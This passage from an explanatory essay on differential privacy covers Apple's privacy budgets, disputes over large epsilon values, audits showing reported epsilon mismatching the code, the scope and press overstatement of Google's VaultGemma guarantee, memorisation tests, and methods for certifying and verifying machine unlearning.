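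Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found the value of ε by decompiling the software, watching it run and editing its configuration files to see what changed. Each record a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, within the range researchers usually recommend. But the software also set a daily allowance for each kind of data. On macOS 10.12.3, a user could send two new words at ε = 2 each, and one emoji, one search hint and ten links into apps at ε = 1 each, for a total of ε = 16 per day.

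The links feature wasn't yet active on macOS, so the total there was 6 in practice. iPhones running iOS 10 did send links but only one new word a day, so their total was 14.

The allowance renewed every day, and any unused part rolled over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days, and then typed two in each of ten languages, would have ten emoji in the next report and ten in the one after. With no lifetime cap, an iPhone that used its full allowance would reach an ε of 98 in a week and 5,110 in a year. Google's comparable system for Chrome had an ε of 2 for each piece of data and a lifetime limit of 8 or 9, according to Wired.

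Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, told Wired that an ε of 14 per day was "relatively pointless" as a safeguard. He gave the example of a person with a one-in-a-million medical condition whose phone reports it daily. The company could be about 50% sure that the person has the condition after one report, and almost certain after two. These figures match the last row of the table, but they assume that the entire budget of 14 is used on a single fact. The configuration files that Tang and colleagues found gave health data a separate allowance of two records a week at ε = 1 each, so reaching 14 would take seven weeks.

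Apple disputed the figures. It told Wired that the researchers had added up budgets for different kinds of data as if someone could combine the data. Apple said it doesn't do this and wasn't sure how anyone could meaningfully link emoji to health records. It added that users had to opt in, and that it built no profiles of individuals over time and threw away IP addresses. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, replied that differential privacy assumes the worst of the company that collects the data. Apple's other measures could change without users knowing, and someone else might link the data in a way Apple hadn't imagined.

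Apple's measures, if it keeps to them, make it much harder to gather one person's records, and the summed ε doesn't account for this. But local differential privacy is appealing because users don't have to rely on the company's conduct. If users' information did stay completely private, that was mostly because of how Apple handled the data, since a theorem with a budget of 14 per day permits much greater privacy loss.

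Apple later published its parameters. An early edition of its *Differential Privacy Overview* lists an ε of 2 or 4 per submission and a daily limit for each feature. Apple also acknowledges there that many observations of a single user could in theory reveal something about their activity. It still claims that "Apple can never associate the data it receives to any individual user", but this claim depends on Apple discarding identifiers, not on the noise. By November 2017, Apple was making a different claim, quoted in The Loop's *Differential Privacy paper from Apple* (2017): "Apple can never reproduce the true data."

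That sentence is hard to reconcile with the method in Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*. To report a website that drains the battery, a device scrambles the site's name into a long code, picks one bit of the code at random and flips it with probability 1/(e⁴ + 1), or about 1.8%. Apple therefore receives the correct bit about 98% of the time. One bit can't identify one site among 250,000, so most users reveal very little. But an observer who had narrowed the possibilities to two sites, and saw a bit on which their codes differed, could go from even odds to 98% certainty.

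Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed the protections in Apple's documents but noted that the total privacy loss, measured by ε, still had no long-run limit. That remains true of the parameters Apple states now. Desfontaines converts them into daily values of ε, which range from 2 for health data types to 16 each for word suggestions and Safari's autoplay feature, with emoji at 4. The six listed budgets add up to 54 a day for someone who uses them all. Desfontaines adds that Apple also strips identifiers and shuffles the records, and that an analysis that included these steps would presumably give a better guarantee against anyone who sees only the shuffled data.

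Apple's more recent announcements contain less detail. In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025), Apple describes how it finds popular prompts for Genmoji, its custom emoji generator, with "a mathematical guarantee that unique or rare prompts aren't discovered". Apple says it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. The post gives neither ε nor the privacy unit, so readers can't calculate how strong the guarantee is.

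### What a large budget is worth

Researchers still disagree about whether a budget like Apple's is worth having. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that the guarantee weakens as ε grows and becomes meaningless for large budgets. They note that the inventors of differential privacy considered values up to 1 "safe", while some real systems have used values above 50. A formal guarantee was attractive because nobody would have to test the published data for leaks afterwards. In their view, organisations that use a positive ε must run those tests anyway, but most of those with large budgets skip them and just call their data "DP-protected".

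This argument goes too far for small budgets. At ε = 1, the theorem shows without any experiment that an observer's 10% suspicion can rise to at most 23%. The argument is much harder to answer for budgets of 7 or 14, because the theorem then allows the observer to become almost certain.

A high ε means only that the data might be unsafe. During the Apple controversy, Paul Francis, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, wrote that the company's ε values "tell us nothing" about how easily a government with a subpoena could identify people in the data. His *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* describes an advertising system that collected statistics from more than 13,000 volunteers with ε set to 1. The team concluded that it could have gathered far more from each person without coming close to identifying anyone. Francis put most of the blame on researchers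 who had advertised "guaranteed privacy" without having a system that was both private and useful.

Experiments with trained models support the view that worst-case bounds overstate the practical risk. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, call the theoretical guarantee at ε ≥ 7 "essentially vacuous", yet they report that models with such budgets have withstood the best attacks available. They explain that the definition has to cover the most vulnerable dataset possible and an attacker who knows every record but one, while real attackers know less. They define a weaker guarantee for attackers who are unsure about the rest of the data, and show that a large ε under the standard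 definition often corresponds to a much smaller value under the weaker one.

A privacy proof that assumes attackers lack certain knowledge is better than a list of failed attacks, but its threat model is narrower than that of the original definition of differential privacy. An organisation that relies on such a proof has to be confident about what attackers don't know. The original definition was popular because it didn't require people to guess this.

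Cyffers defends differential privacy on other grounds, arguing that privacy risk is hard to estimate by any method and that complaints that nobody knows how to set ε push organisations towards methods that have no ε to criticise. Those methods have a poor record. Researchers linked supposedly anonymous Netflix viewing histories to public film reviews, and supporters of the InstaHide technique kept promoting its privacy after an attack showed that the data could be fully reconstructed. Cyffers wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who claims to protect data without differential privacy has to justify that claim.

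Cyffers also argues that moderately large budgets can be reasonable when there are many possible answers. Suppose a phone has 3,790 emoji and reports either the true one or another picked at random. With the survey method's ε of 1.1, the report would be wrong 99.92% of the time. For it to be right 75% of the time, as in the coin-flip survey, ε must be about 9.3. This comparison makes large budgets look a little safer than they are. In the survey, an observer who starts out 50% sure of the answer ends up 75% sure. With the emoji, an observer who thought all 3,790 equally likely learns far more, going from 0.03% to 75%.

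The practical argument for large privacy budgets is that the alternatives are usually worse. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Desfontaines imagines a hospital model that needs ε = 42 to be useful. Better accounting might prove that the same training run has an ε of only 21. Further analysis might show that the ε is 7 for each hospital visit and 2 for each diagnosis, and that most patients made only one visit. If the hospital still finds the budget too large, it could use an older method such as k-anonymity, but Desfontaines would "rather have a large privacy budget than an infinite one". If an attack later succeeds, the hospital can lower ε until the theorem rules the attack out, whereas a broken ad hoc method may need a complete redesign.

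These positions are closer than they look. Cyffers doesn't defend Apple's first deployment, and treats it as an example of "privacy-washing", using privacy as a selling point while providing little of it. (Cyffers says that Apple had advertised a budget of 1, but Tang and colleagues found that Apple had advertised none.) A large ε can be the best choice for an organisation that would otherwise use no formal method, but it can still be a poor basis for telling users that their data is private. Calling such a system "differentially private" without stating ε can lead readers to overestimate how much it protects them.

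A small ε can also mislead. When many phones help train a shared model, engineers can calculate ε for each phone's messages to the server, or for the final model, assuming everyone trusts the server. Cyffers puts the ratio between the two at roughly the square root of the number of phones. With 10,000 phones and the same noise, engineers could report an ε of 8 for the messages or 0.08 for the final model.

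### When the reported ε doesn't match the code

The reported number may also be wrong for the system, because the calculation depends on details of the code that are easy to change.

The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the program works out how each record in a batch of training data would adjust the model. It shrinks any adjustment that is too large, adds random noise to the total and updates the model. Training takes many steps, and composition would make the total privacy budget very large if every record took part in all of them.

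Random sampling reduces the total privacy loss. In Poisson sampling, the program includes each record independently at each step with probability q = (average batch size)/(number of records). Most batches leave out any given record, and an observer doesn't know which ones, so each step uses less of the budget. The usual theorems assume this kind of sampling.

Many programs avoid Poisson sampling because picking records at random from a large dataset is slow, and modern hardware works best when every batch is the same size. Programmers often shuffle the whole dataset instead and cut it into equal batches, so that each record appears exactly once in every pass. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) found that it was common to train with shuffling but report the ε for Poisson sampling, because nobody knows how to calculate a tight guarantee for shuffling. *Revisiting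 the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations still favour shuffling for efficiency.

Annamalai and colleagues audited the difference. In each round of their test, the program runs either with or without a target record, and an attacker guesses which. Let α be the rate at which the attacker wrongly guesses that the record was there, and β the rate at which the attacker misses it. The definition requires 1 − β ≤ e^ε α + δ, so

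ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ)/α).

An attacker who detects the record half the time when it is present, and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when it is absent, shows that ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. To allow for chance, the audit uses upper bounds on the attacker's error rates, α and β, and its results hold with 95% confidence.

For a small network trained on pictures of T-shirts and trousers, the Poisson calculation gave ε = 1.0. With batches of 100, the audit showed that ε was at least 3.46. The limit on how far a 10% suspicion could rise was therefore at least 78%, rather than the 23% implied by ε = 1.0. With batches of 1,000, the audit gave a lower bound of 0.96, which is consistent with the claimed 1.0 but doesn't prove it.

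They also took the training settings of published models and tested them on a simplified version of DP-SGD in which the attacker has as much power as the definition allows. For a model trained on Places-365, a set of photographs of scenes, the reported ε was 7.53 and the audit found 13.54. For one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs also used to test certified classifiers, the reported ε was 6.24 and the audit found 6.39. The Places-365 gap is large, but an ε of 7.53 already offered little formal protection. The gap at ε = 1.0 matters more because the reported value would have given people good reason to feel safe.

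These tests assumed strong attackers. In the T-shirt test, the attacker could see every update to the model and insert one artificial adjustment into each batch. In the simplified version, the attacker controlled every record's contribution, which would ruin a real model. A weaker attacker, who could insert only the target's own adjustment, detected much less. The results show that the stated guarantees were false, because differential privacy has to hold against the strongest attacker in its threat model. But because the tests assumed such strong attackers, they don't show that anyone could extract personal data from the published models. The theorem about Poisson sampling is still true, but the programs didn't meet one of its assumptions.

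Small departures from a proper shuffle can weaken privacy further. Some programs shuffle only part of the data at a time, and others form the batches first and then shuffle their order. Annamalai and colleagues examined public code repositories for non-private training and found these shortcuts in 2.6% of them. When the claimed ε was 0.1, the audits found an actual ε of at least 0.29 for the first shortcut and at least 1.00 for the second.

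Sometimes the sampling is fine and the arithmetic is wrong. Desfontaines found such a case in a project that shared household energy data from the company OhmConnect. The project used a random 12.4% of its data, which reduces the budget, and its technical paper multiplied the original ε of 6.8 by 0.124 to get 0.843. That shortcut is roughly right only when ε is small. The correct formula is

ε = ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)) ≈ 4.72,

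which lets an observer's odds grow 112-fold instead of 2.3-fold. Even 4.72 assumes that the project drew its sample uniformly at random. The paper also mentions sampling separately from different groups of households, and if the formula doesn't cover that method, the budget goes back up to 6.8.

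## VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy

Even when a reported ε is correct, people can mistake what it applies to. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DP-SGD. Google calculated the privacy budget for the kind of sampling it used, so the model avoids the mismatch between shuffling and Poisson sampling. The budget, ε = 2, is low compared with Apple's. Google also published the exact terms of the guarantee, so anyone can compare them with what engineers, marketers and journalists later wrote.

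### Why Google trained the whole model privately

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a huge collection, gathered mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set, such as a company's chat messages. They get much better models if they use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the best image classifier trained from scratch with differential privacy reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while one pretrained without it on four billion web images and then fine-tuned with it reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

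Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, give those figures but object to calling such models "privacy-preserving". They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its users' messages with a very strict privacy budget of ε = 0.1. A user called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model fills in the correct number. The company tells him that it kept its promise, because the model learned the number in pretraining, from a page where he had once posted it alongside some technical documents. The company is fictional, but GPT-2 did reproduce this man's number.

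The company's theorem is true, but it covers only one stage of training, so this is a part-to-whole gap. Tramèr and colleagues argue that explaining differential privacy better would be a difficult remedy, because people already struggle with the definition. Splitting data into a protected and an unprotected class makes it harder to understand, they add, especially since people can't always know which class their own data is in. They also reject the excuse that the harm happened when someone put the data online, because a model can spread the data much further.

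Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), cites this objection and warns that private fine-tuning alone can create "a false sense of security". Google therefore used differential privacy throughout pretraining, so the guarantee covers all the text the model learned from. The tokenizer, which splits text into words and fragments, came from earlier models and has no such guarantee. If Peter W.'s number had appeared in only one passage of VaultGemma's training data, the theorem would protect it.

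### What counts as one

The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 750 English words. The guarantee compares the real training data with a copy in which one sequence is blank.

The data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Training used each sequence about four times on average, as calculated from the batch size and number of training steps. The privacy budget of 2 already accounts for this reuse.

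For a secret that nobody could guess, this is strong protection. Suppose a ten-digit phone number appears in one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would complete it correctly one time in ten billion, by luck. The theorem limits VaultGemma's chance of completing it to

e² × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is less than one in a billion. The limit is much weaker for facts that are easy to guess. If a model trained without the sequence would give the right answer 10% of the time, VaultGemma could give it up to 74% of the time.

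δ is less strict than it looks. It is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences, and designers usually want it to be far smaller than that.

The main limitation is that the guarantee covers a single sequence, while a document or a person can contribute several. Google split long documents into multiple sequences and packed short ones together. Before that, it drew documents from many source datasets and favoured the better ones, so the same document could enter the training data up to seven times, though for most sources the figure was below three. According to the technical report, repeated sequences count as "separate privacy units". The combined guarantee for someone whose posts ended up in forty sequences is therefore much weaker than the guarantee for one sequence.

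### Copies and long documents

Group privacy is the standard way to combine guarantees for several units. Choose any outcome, such as the model completing a certain phone number. Let P₀ be its probability when all k sequences of interest are in the training data, P₁ its probability when one of them is blank, and so on up to Pₖ, when all k are blank. The definition applies at each step, so

P₀ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) P₂ + (1 + e^ε)δ,

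and after k steps

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) Pₖ + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))δ.

The bracket contains k terms, none larger than e^((k−1)ε). Any k sequences therefore have a combined guarantee of

(kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ).

The table applies this formula to VaultGemma. Its last column shows how far an observer's one-in-a-million suspicion could rise, leaving δ aside.

| Sequences | Combined ε | Combined δ | A one-in-a-million suspicion can reach |
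|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 in a million |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 403 in a million |
| 7 | 14 | 0.0001 | 55% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.07 | 99.8% |

So a page that appeared in the data seven times has a budget of 14, the same as the daily iPhone budget that McSherry dismissed. A document that fills ten sequences has a budget of 20 and a δ of 0.07, which is far too large to be reassuring.

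These are loose upper bounds, and they don't measure how much VaultGemma leaks. Adding up the terms in the bracket exactly, instead of rounding each one up to the largest, reduces δ to about 0.00002 for seven sequences and 0.008 for ten. An analysis of the specific noise Google added could probably prove a stronger guarantee. But from thirteen sequences onwards, even the exact sum gives a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

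The ten-sequence figure also applies only to information that runs through the whole document, such as a patient's name that appears on every page. A sentence in only one of the ten sequences keeps the full protection of ε = 2, because blanking that sequence removes it. A sentence copied into several sequences has weaker protection, because blanking one of them leaves the other copies.

Google could have chosen a larger unit to protect than the sequence. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the blog post announcing the model, calls the sequence a natural choice for this data and says that protecting whole users would be better where data maps clearly to users. Web text often has no such mapping. Even with one, a person's secrets can appear in other people's writing. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice,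 who texts her friend Bob about her divorce, which Bob then mentions to Charlie. Removing everything Alice wrote would still leave her secret in Bob's messages.

Information that is repeated many times is often public, and a language model has to learn widely repeated facts to be useful. But some secrets are also repeated many times. Brown and colleagues note that a company's staff may share a credit card number in hundreds of emails, and that more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for a year before publishing anything. A guarantee that weakens with each repetition would protect these secrets poorly.

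In practice, the protection seems to extend beyond a single sequence. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) varied how often a fact appeared in training data and found that a privately trained model learned it only if it appeared several times. With stricter privacy budgets, their models didn't learn the facts even at much higher frequencies. This doesn't establish a safe number of copies for VaultGemma, which was trained differently, but it is evidence that the group bounds overstate the risk.

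### From the theorem to the headlines

Google's clearest description is in the blog post, where Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". They add that if many sequences contain relevant information, the model can generally provide it. The first statement is too strong for facts that are easy to guess, because one sequence can make the model up to seven times as likely to produce them. Still, a reader who remembers both statements will expect the model to reproduce common information.

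The introduction to the technical report states the guarantee more loosely, claiming that private pretraining lets a model learn general patterns "without being overly influenced by any single document or user's data". This is true of a short document that entered the data once. For a long document, a document with seven copies, or a user who wrote a great deal, the claim relies on group bounds, which are much weaker. The report gives the correct unit of privacy two pages later, so a careful reader can work out what the guarantee covers.

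The unit of the guarantee also shifted in a discussion on Hugging Face, which hosts the model. In *What does vaultGemma Consider as PII*, samairtimer had prompted the model with "You can contact me at" and received an email address. An account belonging to Google's organisation replied that the address was fictional, and that the guarantee covers "unique, low-frequency data belonging to any single individual". "Unique" and "low-frequency" are helpful qualifiers, but the theorem does not refer to individuals.

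On its *VaultGemma* product page, Google DeepMind puts ε, δ and the words "sequence-level" directly under the heading "Helps ensure privacy compliance", and promises "efficient training of custom models that are private by design". But the privacy guarantee covers only Google's pretraining data, so a hospital that fine-tunes VaultGemma on patient records in the ordinary way gets no guarantee for those records. To get one, the hospital would have to use differential privacy in its own training as well, and Google provides software for this.

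Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, is worded more carefully on fine-tuning. It recommends the model for sensitive data where "the base model itself" must not carry risks from pretraining. But it states the privacy budget per "training example" without explaining that an example is a 1,024-token sequence. A developer who reads only the card could reasonably assume that an example is a whole web page.

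News reports usually made broader claims than Google did. The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI* says that, in theory, even if Google had trained the model on confidential documents, "those documents could not be reconstructed later". Theory supports this only in part. The claim is fair for distinctive text that occurs once, because reconstruction is then extremely improbable. With seven copies, the general formula gives a bound of about one in 8,000 on the probability of reproducing an unguessable passage, and with a few more copies the theorem no longer rules it out. Confidential documents often exist in many copies, since people forward them and quote them in replies.

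SiliconANGLE's *Google's VaultGemma sets new standards for privacy-preserving AI performance* (2025) left out the conditions and reported that the model "cannot remember or leak sensitive data" and works "without any risk of exposing its training data". Techzine's *Google launches VaultGemma* made the first claim in almost the same words. SiliconANGLE also imagined the model analysing patient data with no risk of a privacy breach. This confuses the training data with the text people later give the model, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

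The same article said that differential privacy came "without any performance hit". Google had said that performance did suffer, comparing the model's usefulness with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while a Gemma 3 model of the same size, trained without differential privacy, scored 40%.

Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* changed the unit of the guarantee to a person, describing a limit on what anyone can learn about "any one person". It also reported that external reviewers had independently verified the guarantee. Google's announcement contains no such statement, so this was a factual error rather than overreading.

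Journalists could state the guarantee's main condition briefly. *Masking Private Data in Training Sets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, opens by saying that the model is "guaranteed not to remember" private details that may appear only once. It later warns that the protection doesn't cover repeated information, such as a celebrity's leaked address that several publications had printed.

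### Two tests for memorisation

Google also checked whether the model repeats its training text. It sampled roughly a million passages uniformly across the sources of the training data, gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each, and compared the model's next 50 with the original. A perfect match counted as exact memorisation, and a match with up to 10% of the tokens changed as approximate memorisation. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind.

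This result is meaningful compared with earlier models. *Masking Private Data in Training Sets* reports that Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, reproduced 0.04% of the passages in Google's comparison, or about 400 in a million. VaultGemma learned from the same collection of text. But Gemma 3 1B, which had no differential privacy, reproduced only 0.0005%, or five in a million, so a model can score very low on this test without a formal guarantee.

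The model could have memorised some of its training data even with a score of zero. With no matches in a million random passages, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million at the usual 95% confidence level. If the sample was representative, the model could have memorised up to about 38,000 sequences from the whole dataset. Google writes in the model card that the result "strongly validates" private training, which is too strong a claim to base on an audit.

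In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) looked for memorisation where it was more likely. They argue that a uniform sample consists mostly of passages that occur once, which language models almost never memorise. They took their passages from an existing benchmark based on the Pile, a public collection of text. They describe each passage as occurring at least five times in the Pile, with a beginning that always leads to the same continuation. After removing passages that didn't convert cleanly to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460 left.

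VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, or about 1,100. Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of about the same size as VaultGemma, completed 10.7%. When the attackers could try five times, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%.

Diwan and colleagues conclude that private training reduces memorisation without eliminating it. The reduction is hard to attribute to privacy alone, because the models differ in other ways. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models memorise more. Llama was trained on different text. VaultGemma is also a weaker model overall, so it may complete fewer passages because it learned less.

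None of this contradicts the theorem, as Diwan and colleagues point out. The guarantee limits how much one sequence adds to the probability of an output, but a model can produce a passage without depending on any one sequence. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) makes the same point about privacy bounds in general, noting that a model can emit a string "for reasons that have nothing to do with the private copy". There are two likely reasons here.

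First, some text is predictable. One of the completed passages is standard code that Apple's software puts into new iPhone apps, and a model could produce much of it without having seen that exact passage. If each passage had occurred in only one training sequence, a model trained without that sequence would have to complete the passage about 1% of the time, on average across passages, for VaultGemma's 7.6% completion rate to be compatible with ε = 2. Nobody has trained such a model, so that rate is unknown.

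The second reason is repetition. In another example, VaultGemma received the first half of a hash, a string of random-looking characters used for checking files, and produced the second half. It couldn't have guessed this, so the output is good evidence that the model memorised something. The hash belongs to a snippet of code that websites use to load the popular library jQuery, so many copies of it probably exist in any large collection of web pages. Since the hash was never a secret, the example also shows that memorisation is different from loss of privacy.

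Outsiders can't determine how many of the 1,100 passages resemble the hash, because Google hasn't published the training data. A passage's frequency in the Pile is only a rough guide to its frequency in Google's separately assembled collection. A passage that appears five times in the Pile could be absent from VaultGemma's data, or could appear 35 times if Google's program sampled each of the five documents seven times. Even the figure for the Pile is uncertain. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) used a subset of the same benchmark and describes its passages as occurring only once.

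Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 short prompts of the form "You can reach Mark at phone number:". In two cases they matched the output to a real person's public details. One completion gave the name and employer of a council worker in London, with a working email address and a phone number, though they could confirm only the number's country code. They rightly describe this as "not calibrated evidence of memorization", because the prompts used very common first names and work addresses follow patterns that a model can guess. Someone whose details appeared in the output might still object, as Peter W. did, and learning that the theorem held would do little to reassure them.

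Google appears not to have replied publicly to these findings. The abstract of *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 conference talk by Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, describes the software behind VaultGemma as "proving that Differential Privacy (DP) works at production scale" and doesn't mention the test. In August 2026 the original blog post still stated that VaultGemma "shows no detectable memorization of its training data". The model card makes the same claim but limits it to "these tests", so it remains accurate.

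## Verifying that a model has unlearned data

VaultGemma's guarantee applied from the start of training. Most models have none, so people who object to the use of their data have to ask for its removal afterwards. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to erasure, with some exceptions. Machine-learning researchers often assume that this right extends to trained models, but this is still disputed.

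Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. This is harder than deleting a record from a database, because a model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, and nobody can pick out the ones that store a particular record.

### Three meanings of "unlearned"

Suppose a company tells a former patient that its model has "unlearned" her medical record. The company may mean that it deleted the record from its training set, that the model is now statistically close to one trained without the record, or that the model can no longer reveal or use what the record contained.

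Deleting Alice's record from the training set does not change a model that has already learned from it. If the company also retrains the model from scratch, her record has no influence on the new model, but that model may still reveal her illness. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the model can infer the illness from similar patients' records and a few public facts that a user types in. Conversely, a filter can block every answer about Alice while her record still affects the model's parameters.

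Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removal, which concerns the data a model learned from, and suppression, which concerns what the model produces. They note that most unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress outputs. Hearing "unlearned" and assuming that suppression is removal, or that removal prevents certain outputs, is an example of a property gap.

### Exact unlearning

Training usually starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so the same data can produce many different models, some more probable than others. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to have the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch without the deleted data.

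Retraining from scratch meets this requirement, and researchers often call it the "gold standard". For a large language model, it could mean repeating the most expensive part of development to fulfill one person's request.

SISA, a method described in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reduces the retraining needed to delete data. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. Deleting a record then affects only one small model, so with 20 parts it takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. But 20 records chosen at random would be spread over about 13 of the parts, so much of the saving disappears if the developer handles them together. Each small model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which tends to reduce accuracy.

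Developers have to choose this design before training. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can convert an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, and they avoid the term "exact unlearning" because people might think it means a method can perfectly unlearn anything. Another condition is that people don't base their deletion requests on models the company has already released, and researchers have attacked SISA by breaking that condition.

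### Certified removal

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) relaxed the requirement, so that the two kinds of model only have to be hard to tell apart. Let A be the training procedure, D the dataset and x the record to remove. A removal method M takes the trained model, A(D), and changes it. It performs ε-certified removal if, for every dataset D, every record x in D and every set T of possible models,

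e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D∖x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

The numerator is the probability that training on all the data and then removing x produces a model in T. The denominator is the probability that training without x produces one. The looser (ε, δ)-certified removal adds a small allowance δ, as differential privacy does. ε limits how well an observer can tell the two procedures apart, as a privacy budget does.

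A model trained with differential privacy satisfies this definition even if M does nothing. Google could in effect answer a request to remove one 1,024-token sequence from VaultGemma by leaving the model unchanged. That would be mathematically sound, but the person who made the request might not agree that the model had forgotten the sequence.

Guo and colleagues designed a fast method for removing data from linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. Their proof assumes a convex loss, meaning that a graph of the error against the weights forms a single bowl. It also requires a penalty on large weights, a limit on how much any one record can affect the weights, and random noise during training.

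Deleting a record moves the lowest point of the bowl slightly. The method uses the slope and curvature at the old lowest point to estimate the new one, and goes there in one step:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where w* is the old set of weights, Δ is the deleted record's pull on them and H is the curvature of the bowl formed by the remaining data. The step usually lands a little off the true lowest point, where some slope remains. For logistic regression, a common linear classifier, this leftover slope is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of records and λ is the strength of the penalty. With a million records and λ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.01.

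Even a small error in removing a record can reveal that it was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each record has its own weight, which is zero unless the record was in the training data. A method that shrinks Alice's weight almost to zero produces a model very close to one retrained without her record, but anyone who looks at the weight can see that her record was used. Similar parameters are therefore not enough, and noise is needed to hide the remaining error.

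The errors from successive removals add up. Noise that gives ε = 0.1 for one removal gives only the weaker guarantee of ε = 1 after ten, so the company eventually has to retrain. Guo and colleagues call certified removal "a very strong notion of removal" and accept that weaker notions may satisfy the people who ask for removal.

The main obstacle is that proofs for convex losses don't apply to neural networks, whose losses usually have many separate low points. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, count only a handful of recent methods with proofs that cover such networks.

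The fast method also needs the rest of the training data to calculate the curvature. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that a method with access to only the model and the deleted data can't, in general, combine a small ε with useful accuracy. The proof considers several datasets that produce nearly the same model, but would produce very different models if the same records were missing. Someone with only the original model and the deleted records can't tell which of those different models unlearning should produce. The exception is when the original model has memorised enough of its training data to reveal the right one, but such memorisation is itself a privacy problem.

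A guarantee can also apply to individual deletion requests when readers assume it applies to users. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that certifies each deletion request separately, provided that all of a user's records are in one request. If a user's records are split across several requests, as when someone deletes old photographs a few at a time, the guarantee can fail in the worst case.

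### Checking a provider's claim

People who ask for data to be deleted from a model usually can't watch it happen. Xue and colleagues divide methods for checking the deletion into two types. Behavioural verification tests the model's responses, while parametric verification examines its parameters or the record of how training produced them.

One behavioural check is a membership inference attack on the deleted data. Another is a backdoor test, which users have to prepare in advance. They add a hidden pattern and a false label to some of their own data, so that a model trained on it gives the false label whenever the pattern appears. If the model still does this after the deletion, the provider hasn't removed the data.

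Membership inference tests can look reassuring because they usually average over randomly chosen records. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) targeted records that models were especially likely to memorise. Their attack on one unlearning method recognised up to 54% of the deleted text sequences, while wrongly flagging 1% of sequences that had never been in the training data. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a sequence had been in the training data by up to 54. They conclude that most inexact unlearning methods "cannot closely approximate retraining".

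Different tests of unlearning can also give conflicting results. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one test and failed another, and they warn that providers could publish only the favourable results.

The most demanding parametric check is to replay the training. The provider supplies a log of the data used in each step and the parameters before and after it. A verifier repeats the steps, confirms that they produce the final model and checks that the deleted data never appear.

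### The same model from different data

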